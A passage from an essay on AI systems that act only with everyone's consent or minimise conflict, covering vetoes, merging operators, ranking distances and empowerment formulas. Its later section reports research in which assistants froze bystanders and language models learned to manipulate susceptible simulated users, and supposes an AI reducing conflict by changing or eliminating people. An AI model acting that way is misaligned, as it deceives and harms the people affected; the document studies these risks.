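The first term falls as *k* rises. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of the book, explains that it reaches zero when *k* = *n* because nobody willingly accepts a harm they can veto. The second term rises with *k* because a larger group takes longer to persuade. According to *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if harm from other people's decisions didn't matter.

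*The Rule of Unanimity*, the chapter between them, gives the example of an oil field whose many owners would all gain from a limit on drilling. But if a majority sets the quotas, an owner with unusually modern equipment may get a quota that doesn't suit him. Only a veto guarantees that he won't lose from decisions the others make. The chapter concludes that if reaching agreement took no time or effort, everyone should want unanimity. Because it does, everyone may have reason to agree unanimously to decide some questions by majority.

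The best argument for giving an AI's subjects a veto is that an AI could make agreement much easier to reach. It could negotiate with everyone at once and test millions of compromises far faster than a parliament could. But *D* includes more than time. Some people hold out because they expect to be paid to agree, and others sincerely refuse every offer.

### Holdouts and the status quo

Ruth, Karim and Lotte all want the AI to repair the drain. If each has a veto, Karim can refuse until the others let him have the bench he wants in the courtyard, and Ruth can do the same to get her pear tree. An AI that goes by what people actually prefer needn't give in to a bluff, because it can tell that Karim would rather have the drain repaired, even without the bench. This doesn't work if Karim really prefers a flooded courtyard to a deal that gives him no more than anyone else.

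The worst holdouts may be people who hate others but are willing to make a deal. Suppose an AI counts only the preferences of two people, a version of Bob who will make a deal and thinks half of humanity are heretics, and an altruist who wants the average life to go as well as possible. Bob won't agree to anything unless the heretics suffer. The altruist will accept this if everyone else gains enough to raise the average. Cederborg concludes that their only Pareto improvements make some lives much better and others much worse. The people who suffer can't veto the outcome because the AI doesn't count their preferences.

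Vetoes also favour whatever is already happening. Buchanan and Tullock argue that if a factory's smoke really harms its neighbours, some scheme that taxes the neighbours and pays the firm to clean its chimney will win everyone's support. Suppose the smoke does 100 units of damage and a filter costs 60. If the town is already smoky, the neighbours have to pay the firm at least 60 to install the filter. If the air is still clean, the firm would have to pay the neighbours at least 100 for permission to pollute, so it buys the filter itself. The air ends up clean in both cases, but in the first the victims pay for it.

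The political philosopher Brian Barry criticised Buchanan and Tullock for this bias in the 1960s. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae (1975) went further and argued that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible, because nobody can avoid being vulnerable to other people's authority. If the firm vetoes the filter, the neighbours still have to breathe the smoke, even though nobody asked for their consent.

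In *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, Munger and Vanberg (2021) separate two complaints about the rule. The first is that the rule treats options unequally. Suppose five people vote under a two-thirds rule and three want a change. The change fails because three out of five is less than two-thirds. If everyone switched sides, three people would want to keep the status quo, and they would succeed. The second is that the rule treats people unequally, since those who like the status quo can impose it on the rest.

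Munger and Vanberg take both complaints seriously, but they reply that critics need some other standard for deciding whether a status quo, or a change to it, is legitimate. Buchanan doubted that any standard existed apart from agreement. He thought any agreed change had to start from the status quo, not that the status quo was good. The reply is a fair challenge to critics, but it is little help to an AI's builders, who still have to choose which of the four baselines to start from.

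The bias matters most when the status quo is terrible. In the 2012 LessWrong thread, one participant worried that a rule requiring broad consensus would let a minority who think death is good for people stop an AI from ending death. A rule requiring little consensus, on the other hand, might let a majority kill people. Another participant replied that people agree more readily on leaving each other alone than on abolishing death, and that if everyone left each other alone, those who wanted to live longer could.

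This works for someone who simply wants to die at the usual age. It doesn't work for someone who wants everyone else to as well. The first participant's rough estimate was that tens of per cent of the world's population reject non-interference, including many who want laws against certain ways of changing oneself. Some opponents of ending death might come round if the AI dealt with their reasons, such as overcrowding or dictators who never die. The rest would keep their veto, and tens of millions of people would go on dying every year. By the inaction baseline, the veto makes none of them worse off, since they would have died anyway. (CEV's lower threshold for preventing things would help only if ageing counts as a thing to prevent.)

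### Winning objectors over

One reply is that an AI could compensate people who lose. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, which economists often use, a change is acceptable if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. Buchanan rejected this test, and Munger and Vanberg give two of his reasons. He thought people's preferences take shape only when they choose, and that even if preferences existed beforehand, no outsider could know them. So in his view, somebody has to actually pay the compensation, and the losers have to accept it.

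An AI that acts on its prediction of what people would accept skips the second step. Buchanan wasn't always so strict either. Liberty Matters (2013) says he sometimes relied on "conceptual unanimity", which his fellow economist Leland Yeager liked to say meant not unanimity. In the same way, extrapolated consent is not consent. Actual payment is safer, but it still does nothing for Bob, and it gives people a reason to develop objections that take large payments to settle.

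Another reply is to judge a whole series of decisions by what each person can expect from it. Suppose an AI makes 30 decisions about the courtyard, and in each one two neighbours gain 3 units each and the third loses 1. The neighbour who loses would veto each decision. But if each neighbour is equally likely to lose each time, each can expect to gain 30 × (3 + 3 − 1)/3 = 50 units, so all three have reason to accept the series in advance. Lotte has less reason to accept if most of the decisions are about lighting, because her bedroom faces the lamp and she knows she will usually lose. The better an AI is at predicting the results of its decisions, the fewer people will be uncertain enough about those results to accept the series in advance.

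Looking ahead can also give people a reason to prefer a veto. Parisi and Klick (2001), in *The Disunity of Unanimity*, consider three people who will repeatedly divide something of fixed value. Suppose unanimity gives each a third, majority rule gives two of them half each, and dictatorship gives one of them everything. If each person is equally likely to end up in any position, the average share is a third under all three rules. But people who dislike risk will prefer unanimity, because it never leaves them with nothing. If satisfaction is the square root of a person's share, average satisfaction is 0.58 under unanimity, 0.47 under majority rule and 0.33 under dictatorship. This assumes that the three always reach agreement. If a failed negotiation leaves everyone with nothing, unanimity is better than majority rule only if they agree more than about 82 per cent of the time, which three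 people might manage but eight billion wouldn't.

### Trade, abundance and principles

Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes collective unanimity, in which the whole community must authorise an action, from individual unanimity, in which any number of people who agree on something may go ahead. Markets work the second way, so they get a great deal done without asking everybody. People trade only when they expect to benefit, so voluntary exchange tends to produce Pareto improvements, though imperfectly. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue for relying on individual unanimity. They would strengthen voluntary exchange and spread advanced AI among many owners, rather than give one AI the right goal.

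Exchange makes progress possible because outsiders can't veto it, so it isn't a version of the restriction. If Ruth buys a brighter lamp from Karim, both gain, but Lotte sleeps worse. People also need something to trade. Peterson and colleagues expect human skills to lose most of their value once machines outperform people at everything. They suggest giving everyone capital through what Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, called Inheritance Day. On one chosen day, everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, most of it in a trust that pays out gradually. This would set a new baseline for trade, since everyone would start with that share on top of whatever they already had.

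Drexler has also argued that vast new resources would make agreement easier. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), he considers the case where satisfaction grows with the logarithm of a person's resources. Suppose two people each start with half of everything. If the total grows by 50 per cent and they share it equally, each gains ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If one of them seized 90 per cent instead, that person would gain ln 2.7, or about 0.99, and the other would be poorer than before. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal share brings each a gain of about 6.91. Seizing 90 per cent brings about 7.50, which is less than a tenth more, and still leaves the other person with 200 times what they had.

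The risk of conflict strengthens the point. Suppose a failed attempt to seize 90 per cent leaves a person with only what they have today. With 50 per cent growth, sharing is better only if the attempt is more than 59 per cent likely to fail. With thousandfold growth, an 8 per cent chance of failure is enough to make sharing better.

The step from 50 to 90 per cent adds the same satisfaction, ln 1.8, in both cases. It is small only compared with what either person gains by sharing. Drexler recognises this, and says the argument depends on people viewing the outcomes from where they stand now, as a single great change. That seems a reasonable description of how most people would feel, though perhaps not the most ambitious ones.

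Abundance is a good answer to competition for resources, and so to many of the objections an AI would actually meet, but it does little to resolve opposition. Being a thousand times richer wouldn't reconcile Bob to an AI that spares Dave, or give Intef and Ahmose a second set of original stones. Drexler hopes for outcomes in which "(almost) everyone" is better off, and accepts that people who value power over others remain a problem. Under the no-objection version, the people left out by "almost" can stop everything.

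The philosopher Iason Gabriel looks instead for agreement on principles for governing AI. People who disagree about how to live may still accept the same principles, each for their own reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred and others because rights reduce suffering. Gabriel also suggests asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position or beliefs. They would probably want AI to be safe and to allow human control, for instance.

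This would let a restricted AI make one request for consent instead of billions. It resembles Buchanan and Tullock's idea of agreeing on rules instead of on each decision. But principles win agreement partly by being vague. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that the documents converged on values such as fairness and privacy but differed widely over what these meant and how to apply them. Protection from violence has broad support, but it gives an AI little guidance on how to use its spare time. A right to housing or health care would give more guidance, but fewer people support it.

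Today's agreement may not last, either. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on the world after advanced AI, says that current moral agreement is no reason to expect people to converge on wanting whatever is best. And Bob would refuse any principle that let Dave go free. Gabriel's approach can deal with him only by asking what people would accept if they regarded each other as free and equal, which is sensible but means that Bob no longer has a veto.

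### Those who can't object

Infants, animals and people who don't exist yet raise the reverse problem, because they can't use a veto. Under the unanimity version, the AI can't repair the drain if a baby has no opinion about it. Under the no-objection version, the baby's silence counts as permission, so the AI could pay for the repair with money that somebody had saved for the baby.

The natural solution is to let someone object on behalf of those who can't, but that person gains an extra veto for each one they represent. A mother of five would have six vetoes, and if she and the father disagreed about their children's schooling, either could block the other. Animals would need advocates too, and one might veto every farm while another vetoed every attempt to protect rabbits from foxes. The AI's builders could let advocates object only to serious harm. This fits the other half of davidad's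 request, that plans should be good for people "from a depersonalized well-being perspective" as well as by their own standards. An AI can apply that test to a baby or a fox, even though neither has views about its plans. But it would need a theory of well-being, and it would be protecting their interests rather than avoiding their objections.

Future people are harder to protect, because what the AI does now affects which people will exist. Suppose it moves a city to a site where the well runs dry a century later. The move changes which couples meet, so the people who go thirsty would never have been born without it. Unless their lives are worse than not existing at all, they are no worse off than if the AI had done nothing or had never existed. An AI that used either baseline could therefore leave them without water and not break its rule.

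An equal share is a better standard, because a thirsty person can compare what they have with what they were due, regardless of who they might otherwise have been. Inheritance Day doesn't give later generations an equal share, since it divides the resources among people alive on one day and leaves everyone born later to rely on gifts. To include later generations, the AI would have to set something aside for each of them. It would also have to know how many people there will ever be to calculate an equal share, and that number depends partly on its own decisions.

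## Measuring which option conflicts least

An AI that can't avoid every objection can still try to choose the option that causes the least conflict. To do that, it needs a way to score the options, and reasonable methods rank them differently even in small decisions.

Suppose the courtyard drain has flooded again, and the AI can repair it only by cutting off somebody's water. Two more neighbours, Omar and Ines, share the pipes with Ruth, Karim and Lotte. Option A leaves Lotte without water for ten days. Option B leaves all five neighbours without water for three days. Option C leaves Ruth and Karim without water for four days.

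| | Ruth | Karim | Omar | Ines | Lotte | People who lose | Sum | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Let ℓᵢ(*x*) be person *i*'s loss under option *x*, here the number of days without water. The AI could minimise any of these:

- the number of people who lose, meaning those with ℓᵢ(*x*) > 0
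- the number of unsatisfied wishes, meaning those that don't include *x* among their outcomes
- the sum of losses, Σᵢ ℓᵢ(*x*)
- the largest single loss, maxᵢ ℓᵢ(*x*)

If each person has one wish, for uninterrupted water, then the first two measures are the same and the AI chooses A. If it minimises the sum, it chooses C, and if it minimises the largest loss, it chooses B.

The three measures reflect different moral views. Someone who counts losers treats every loss as equally important, and would choose A even if it left Lotte without water for a year. Someone who adds up losses reasons like a utilitarian, accepting a loss to one person whenever it spares the others more in total, and would choose A over B if C weren't available. Minimising the largest loss resembles the maximin rule, associated with Rawls, which ranks societies by how their worst-off members fare. This approach protects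 Lotte but ignores how many people lose. Choosing B over C spares Ruth and Karim one day each but adds three days for each of the other three people, and B would still be the choice under this approach if three thousand people were in Omar's position.

The *p*-th-power average from *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, applied to losses, can represent each of these views, depending on *p*. It ranks the options in the same order as Σᵢ ℓᵢ(*x*)ᵖ. When *p* is close to zero, every loss counts as about 1, so the sum is roughly the number of people who lose. When *p* is 1, the sum is the total loss, and as *p* grows, the largest loss matters more. In the example, the AI chooses A if *p* is below about 0.76, C if it is between 0.76 and 3.19, and B if it is higher.

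### Majority and arbitration

Logicians face the same choice when they combine information from sources that contradict each other. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) reviews methods for doing this, most of which work for goals as well as beliefs. Some methods pick maximal consistent sets of statements, while others pick the outcome closest to what everybody said. To find someone's distance from an outcome, the AI counts the facts that would have to change for that person to have everything they asked for.

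In one example, four co-owners of a block of flats consider building a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more will raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't care about the rent. The third wants nothing built and no rent rise. The fourth wants the court and the car park but no rent rise, which is impossible.

| Outcome | First and second owners | Third owner | Fourth owner | Sum |
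|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build all three, rent rises | 0 each | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Build only the court, or only the car park | 2 each | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Build nothing | 3 each | 0 | 2 | 8 |

A majority operator adds up the distances, so it selects the option of building everything, which gives the third owner nothing he wanted. An arbitration operator is designed to satisfy each person as far as possible. The one that Konieczny and Pino Pérez use compares options by their largest distance, then by their second largest if those are equal, and so on. It selects building either the court or the car park, which leaves everyone at most two facts away from what they asked for.

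The number of people who hold a view also affects the two operators differently. If three more owners shared the third owner's view, the sum would select building nothing, while the arbitration operator would still select building the court or the car park. Konieczny and Pino Pérez define majority operators, such as the sum, as those under which any group's view prevails if enough people repeat it.

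For the drain, the majority operator chooses C and the arbitration operator chooses B. Comparing losses in order, from largest to smallest, is better than comparing only the largest. If Lotte lost three days under a new option and nobody else lost anything, the largest loss would be the same as B's, but the arbitration operator would choose the new option over B.

This protection disappears if the AI records only whether people lose, not how much. Every loss then counts as 1, and Konieczny and Pino Pérez note that the two operators become identical, so both choose A.

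The case for the majority operator has to be moral, because a common argument for majorities, Condorcet's jury theorem, doesn't apply to goals. Under the theorem, a large majority is very likely to be right about a yes-or-no question if people judge independently and each is right more than half the time. This assumes that the question has a right answer, and as Konieczny and Pino Pérez observe, it makes little sense to speak of a group's "true goal".

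They also describe operators that accept only outcomes that fully satisfy at least one person. For example, if several doctors recommend different treatments, following one doctor is safer than mixing the treatments. Such an operator would rule out building only the tennis court, which nobody asked for, but it would also rule out many ordinary compromises, so it seems a poor general rule for wishes.

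A single number also doesn't show what people disagree about. If four people each get everything they want except one thing, the distances are the same whether they are all missing the same thing or four different things. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe methods that record which facts each person wanted to be different. An AI with that record could see when one further change would satisfy all four.

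### Comparing rankings

*Disjunctive Merging* treats a person's list of wishes as a voter's very coarse ranking. If people give full rankings instead, the AI can measure conflict without measuring losses.

The Kendall distance between two rankings, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking *r* with the smallest total distance from everyone's,

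Σᵢ *K*(*r*, *r*ᵢ),

where *K* is the Kendall distance and *r*ᵢ is person *i*'s ranking. When Ruth, Karim and Lotte ranked a pear tree, a bench, a pond and bare gravel for the corner of the courtyard, Ruth's ranking differed from each of the others by one pair, while Karim's and Lotte's differed by two. Ruth's ranking has a total distance of 2, which is the lowest possible, so the AI would plant the tree.

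For the drain, Ruth and Karim rank the options A, B, C, and Lotte ranks them C, B, A. Omar and Ines rank A and C equally, above B. The AI compares the options two at a time, ignoring ties, and counts how often each possible ranking goes against someone's preference. The ranking A, C, B does so four times and every other ranking at least five, so the AI chooses A. Lotte's ranking shows that she likes A least, but not that she would lose ten days because of it.

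Ignoring strength avoids having to compare one person's loss with another's, but a minor inconvenience then counts as much as a disaster.

Kemeny's method is also hard to compute. Three options have six possible rankings, but ten have more than 3.6 million and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that finding Kemeny's ranking is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every large case. Finding the outcome that satisfies the most wishes is also NP-hard if the wishes concern combinations of facts.

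The difficulty of finding the best-scoring option is probably the least serious fault of these measures, because a powerful AI could usually find one that scores close to the best. But if two options score almost equally and each harms different people, the choice between them may depend on where the AI happened to search first.

### Splitting wishes and comparing people

People can also change the result by splitting their wishes, as Ruth could with her wish for a seat, and this is more worrying. If Lotte asks separately for water to drink, to wash in and to flush with, option A leaves three wishes unsatisfied and C leaves only two, so the AI chooses C. If Ruth then splits her wish into three as well, C leaves four unsatisfied and the AI goes back to A. If everybody lists a separate wish for each day, the count becomes the sum of losses.

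Measuring each person's distance from an outcome avoids this, because the distance doesn't depend on how many items they used to describe what they want. But the distance is a number of facts, and somebody decides what counts as one fact. Suppose the chairman of the co-owners records the rent rise as two facts, one for this year and one for next year. Building everything now then has a total distance of 7, and building only the court or the car park still has 6. The majority operator therefore gives a different result, even though everyone still wants the same things.

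Comparing options by the sum of losses or by the largest loss requires a common scale, on which a loss of 3 is equally bad for everyone. Counting days without water may not provide one, because Ines has a newborn baby, and three days might be as bad for her as nine would be for Omar. If the AI records her loss under B as 9, B's largest loss is no longer the smallest, and the AI chooses C. Konieczny and Pino Pérez think a common scale is reasonable for a set of identical sensors but often unrealistic for reasoning agents. Some methods don't need a common scale, but they support far fewer conclusions.

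People can also exaggerate. If Ruth tells the AI that C would be as bad for her as seven days without water, the sum for C rises to 11 and the AI chooses A. Konieczny and Pino Pérez report that very few merging methods prevent such manipulation. An AI that could read people's preferences directly wouldn't have to trust Ruth's report, but it would still have to compare her loss with Lotte's.

One way to get a common scale is to stretch or shrink each person's utilities, the numbers that represent how good each option is for them, so that everyone's utilities have the same variance. Variance measures how far the numbers spread around their average. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* shows that this method could give one unusual person control of the AI. Cederborg imagines a man, also called Bob, who gives the highest possible utility to one option and the lowest to every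 other.

Suppose there are *N* options, and Bob gives his favourite a utility of 1 and the rest 0. The standard deviation of his utilities is about 1/√*N*, so dividing by it makes the gap between his favourite and everything else about √*N*. Now suppose eight billion other people have utilities spread evenly between their best and worst options. After the same adjustment, each has a gap of √12, or about 3.5, between best and worst. Even if they all agree on the best option and all rank Bob's favourite last, their combined opposition is about 2.8 × 10¹⁰. Bob outweighs them once *N* is more than about 8 × 10²⁰.

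An AI could easily have that many options, for instance if it were choosing the design of its own successor. Cederborg describes designs that give each person's delegate anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. Varying the votes of just two delegates produces about 10⁴⁰ designs. Ordinary people would find huge numbers of these almost as good as their favourite, but Bob wants exactly one, and he gets it even if everyone else dreads that successor.

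Setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1 would stop Bob, because his gap would be no larger than anyone else's. But it would also treat Omar's three days without water as equal to Lotte's ten, since each is that person's worst case. The total loss is then 1 under A, 3.8 under B and 2 under C, so A now comes out best. Equalising the variances also favours A in this example. Arithmetic can't show whether Lotte's loss is really larger than Omar's, so the builders have to decide what makes losses comparable.

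### Staying close to everyone's views

Goertzel's *Coherent Aggregated Volition* searches for the goals and beliefs most similar to everyone's own. It compares beliefs as well as goals because what a goal means often depends on what a person believes.

Finding the option that conflicts least requires a measure of similarity, and people may disagree about that measure too. Goertzel expected them to disagree less about it than about goals. He suggested choosing a compact measure that is close, on average, to the ones people would use. Comparing those measures requires yet another measure, which somebody has to assume. He thought that going any further would be overkill. This is sensible, but it means that the builders choose where the regress stops.

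Goertzel also wanted the result to be compact, which could work against minorities. A short summary of what eight billion people want is likely to leave out wishes that only a few thousand have, and omitting them might hardly change the average similarity.

Goertzel was more interested in keeping the result recognisably human. He expected his method to preserve more of humanity's bad side than CEV would, because it is based on people largely as they are and changes as they change. His one modest filter was to consider the goals people have in a reflective mood, rather than in a rage.

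Goertzel also thought a simple version was already possible in 2010, using artificial agents whose goals and beliefs are statements in logic. The operators that Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe do much of what such a prototype would need. Goertzel later worried that readers had taken him to mean averaging. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he clarified in 2012 that he wanted a "conceptual blend" of different values. People sometimes resolve disagreements creatively in this way, but a blend is even harder to turn into a formula than an average.

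### Counting what people can still do

Another approach is to measure what an outcome leaves people able to do, regardless of whether they like it. This handles opposition quite well. Karim may hate the idea of Ruth praying, but he can still do everything he could before.

Researchers first developed the approach to stop AI systems from causing damage that nobody had told them to avoid. In *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) rewarded an artificial agent for staying able to complete other tasks later. They found that this can give it a reason to interfere with other agents, whose irreversible actions might leave it with fewer possible tasks. For example, it might stop Karim from eating the last apple. To address this, they counted only tasks that would still be possible under a default course of action, such as doing nothing. In settings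 without chance events, this removes the reason to interfere.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) instead counts the abilities of the agents who come next. Its agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and when it finishes, it receives an extra reward that depends on how well those later agents can do. It doesn't need to know exactly who they are or what they want, only how likely various possibilities are.

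In one set of experiments, a simulated cook uses a kitchen before someone else does. In each cell below, the first number is how many extra steps the cook takes, and the second is how many extra steps the next person needs, compared with finding the kitchen as it was at the start.

| What the cook considers | Salad | Peanuts | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own task | 0, can't finish | 0, can't finish | 0, can't finish | 0, 0 |
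| What it could do next itself | 1, 0 | 1, can't finish | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| What the next person could do | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, a cook that considers the future closes the fridge so the food doesn't spoil. In the peanut task, the next person has an allergy, and only a cook that considers that person's abilities takes the two steps to disinfect the kitchen. A cook that imagines itself returning just cleans up. It also puts the salt on a shelf that the next person, who is shorter, takes longer to reach. In the cookie task, both considerate cooks turn on the oven for the next person, which saves two steps.

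Alamdari and colleagues tried three ways of calculating the extra reward. If *s* is the state in which the agent leaves things, *s*₀ is the starting state, *V*(*s*) is how well a later agent can do from *s*, and *P*(*V*) is the probability attached to that *V*, the three are

- the expected value, Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s*)
- the worst case, min *V*(*s*)
- the expected value without credit for improvements, Σ *P*(*V*) × min(*V*(*s*), *V*(*s*₀)).

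Three formulas were compared in a grid where six agents take turns playing with a doll. If the first agent uses the expected value, it leaves the doll near most of the others. If it uses the worst case, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. If it uses the third formula, it puts the doll back where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one agent. The three formulas closely resemble the sum, the largest loss and the no-objection version, respectively.

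The results also depend on how much weight the agent gives to others. In one experiment, five agents may later need a key that the first agent has used. With a weight of 1, the first agent leaves the key where two of them can reach it. With a weight of 5, it walks further and leaves the key where four can reach it, and with a weight of 25, it walks far enough to leave the key where all five can.

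Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in a preprint of *Be Considerate*, give scores for two agents who work at the same time and need the same key. A selfish first agent scores −24 and leaves the other with −123. If the first agent gives the other's score a weight above 1/90, it takes one extra step to return the key, and the scores become −25 and −33. With a weight above 1, it lets the other use the key first, and the scores become −33 and −25. The total is the same, so the extra consideration only changes who waits. In a related experiment in the 2022 paper, a very high weight lowered the average score.

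Consideration for one person can also make somebody else worse off. In another experiment, a neighbour hates people walking through her garden. With a weight of 1 for her, the agent walks around the garden, but with a weight of 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

In these experiments, the other agents follow fixed habits, and researchers supply the information about what those agents can do. Alamdari and colleagues warn that wrong information could make the acting agent harmful, and that different agents' rewards may not be on a common scale. The acting agent might also avoid finishing its task to delay the penalty for its effects on others.

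*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) later applied the idea to agents that plan with an explicit model of the world. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggested giving more weight to whoever is doing worst, or letting groups vote on what the agent should value on their behalf, but reported no new experiments.

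Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested what happens when an assistant considers only its user. They measured a person's empowerment by how strongly that person's actions affect what happens a few moves later. The assistant shared a small grid with its user and a bystander. The bystander counted as disempowered if they had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. Across 400 randomly generated layouts, this happened in 27 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on what the assistant could do and how it had learned to help.

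Sometimes the assistant blocked the bystander's way. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant never moved it because the user had no reason to go there. An assistant that did nothing would also have left the box there, so leaving the bystander trapped would not count as a loss if the baseline were inaction.

When Yang and colleagues instead trained the assistant to increase the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander, weighted equally, the bystander usually did better or about the same. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one significantly increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and other weights were possible.

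Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a more complete formula. A person's power depends on how many possible goals they could reach and how reliably. Someone who can be sure of reaching whichever of *k* goals they choose has log₂ *k* bits of power, so a choice between two goals is one bit and a choice between 1,024 is ten. If *I*ₕ is the power of person *h*, the group's power at a given moment is

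*P* = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξ*I*ₕ),

where the Greek letter ξ sets how strongly the AI favours people with little power.

Suppose each of the five neighbours starts with ten bits of power, and the numbers for A, B and C are losses. Maximising *P* then means minimising Σ 2^(ξℓ). With ξ = 1, A scores 1,028, B scores 40 and C scores 35, so the AI chooses C. With ξ = 2, A scores more than a million, B scores 320 and C scores 515, so the AI chooses B. It avoids A in both cases because A would leave Lotte with no choices.

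A high enough ξ can protect one person from any number of others. Heitzig and Potham prove that if *k* is no more than 2^ξ − 1, no gain to *k* others who have one bit of power each can justify taking away one person's last bit. At ξ = 33, *k* can be more than eight billion. They acknowledge that such strong protection may seem extreme.

The AI doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants, so nobody can gain by exaggerating or by splitting a wish. But the builders have to list the possible goals. If they list a hundred ways to decorate a flat and only one way to practise a religion, being unable to practise the religion will look like a small loss. Heitzig and Potham base their results on simple mathematical models and leave tests in large, realistic settings for later.

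### Changing people instead of outcomes

All these measures depend on who is affected, and most also depend on what those people prefer. A powerful AI could change both. If it persuaded Lotte not to mind going without water, option A would cause no loss to anyone and would be the best option whether the AI counted losers, added up losses or looked at the largest loss. If Lotte died, A would also cause no loss to anyone still alive.

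Measuring power doesn't automatically solve this. In the example with ξ = 1, A scores 1,028 because Lotte loses everything. If the AI leaves her out once she is gone, A scores 4, which is far better than C. Heitzig and Potham designed their formula so that adding an all-powerful person doesn't change the result. Removing someone from the calculation therefore has the same effect as giving them unlimited power. The AI would have to keep counting people after they die, at least when it was responsible for their deaths.

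The nearest experimental case is a version of Yang and colleagues' grid in which the assistant could freeze the bystander for three moves at a time. An assistant that tried to infer the user's goal and help with it disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts. In the case they examined closely, it repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was near. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. An assistant that tried to increase the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in only 27 per cent of layouts, perhaps because its calculations already allowed for the bystander's movements. Neither assistant was minimising conflict, but freezing the bystander made it easier for the first to help the user.

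An AI could also change what people believe. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might sometimes give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if this increased people's power by helping them cooperate. They suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI expects. In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith study the related problem of an AI unintentionally changing people's beliefs.

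Language models can already change people's minds. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. Methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. In work they presented in 2025, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. The models were trained to win approval rather than to reduce conflict, but changing the user was one way to get a better score.

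Influencing people's goals is not always bad. Goertzel thought that teaching people to reflect on their goals before combining them was surely a good idea, and education often reduces conflict. But a commenter on his post valued a healthy variety of goals and beliefs, and minimising conflict gives an AI no reason to protect that variety.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting what they can't have, usually without noticing. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from learning something new about the grapes, and from deliberately training oneself to want less. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if their circumstances have shaped those wants in this way. The same problem arises when an AI consults people's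 present preferences. If Lotte has stopped minding the courtyard lamp because complaining never worked, the AI will find no conflict.

One remedy is to judge every option by the preferences people had before the AI began to influence them. Persuading Lotte not to want water would then do nothing to reduce the conflict, and killing her would conflict with her earlier wish to live. But this method would also count any adaptive preferences she already had, and it gives no guidance about people born later. Another remedy is to judge options by what people would have come to prefer without the AI, but this brings back the difficulties of using a world without the AI as the baseline.

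In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a good outcome when an AI can influence what people want. Each one either allowed undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious. For example, fixing people's preferences in advance makes the AI too cautious. If Lotte had put up with the lamp for years before the AI arrived, and later decided for herself that she wanted it off, the AI would have to ignore her new preference.

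## What systems that search for agreement have found

Several research teams have built systems that look for agreement among real people, and their results suggest how much agreement a restricted AI might find. The systems work with statements of opinion or short rules. None of them carries out the wishes it collects, so no participant had to live with the result.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system that drafts statements for small groups. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Their experiments involved 5,734 UK adults.

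Groups of about five people receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predictions to pick the top few. The participants then vote on these themselves, write criticisms of the winner, and vote again on a revised set. A round takes about 15 minutes.

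In 75 groups, participants compared the machine's statement with one by a member of their own group, whom the researchers had trained as a mediator and offered a bonus for writing well. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. In other groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first version 64 to 68 per cent of the time.

Participants' opinions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, everyone was on the same side of the question 22.8 per cent of the time before the discussions and 38.6 per cent afterwards. When participants only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, agreement didn't rise.

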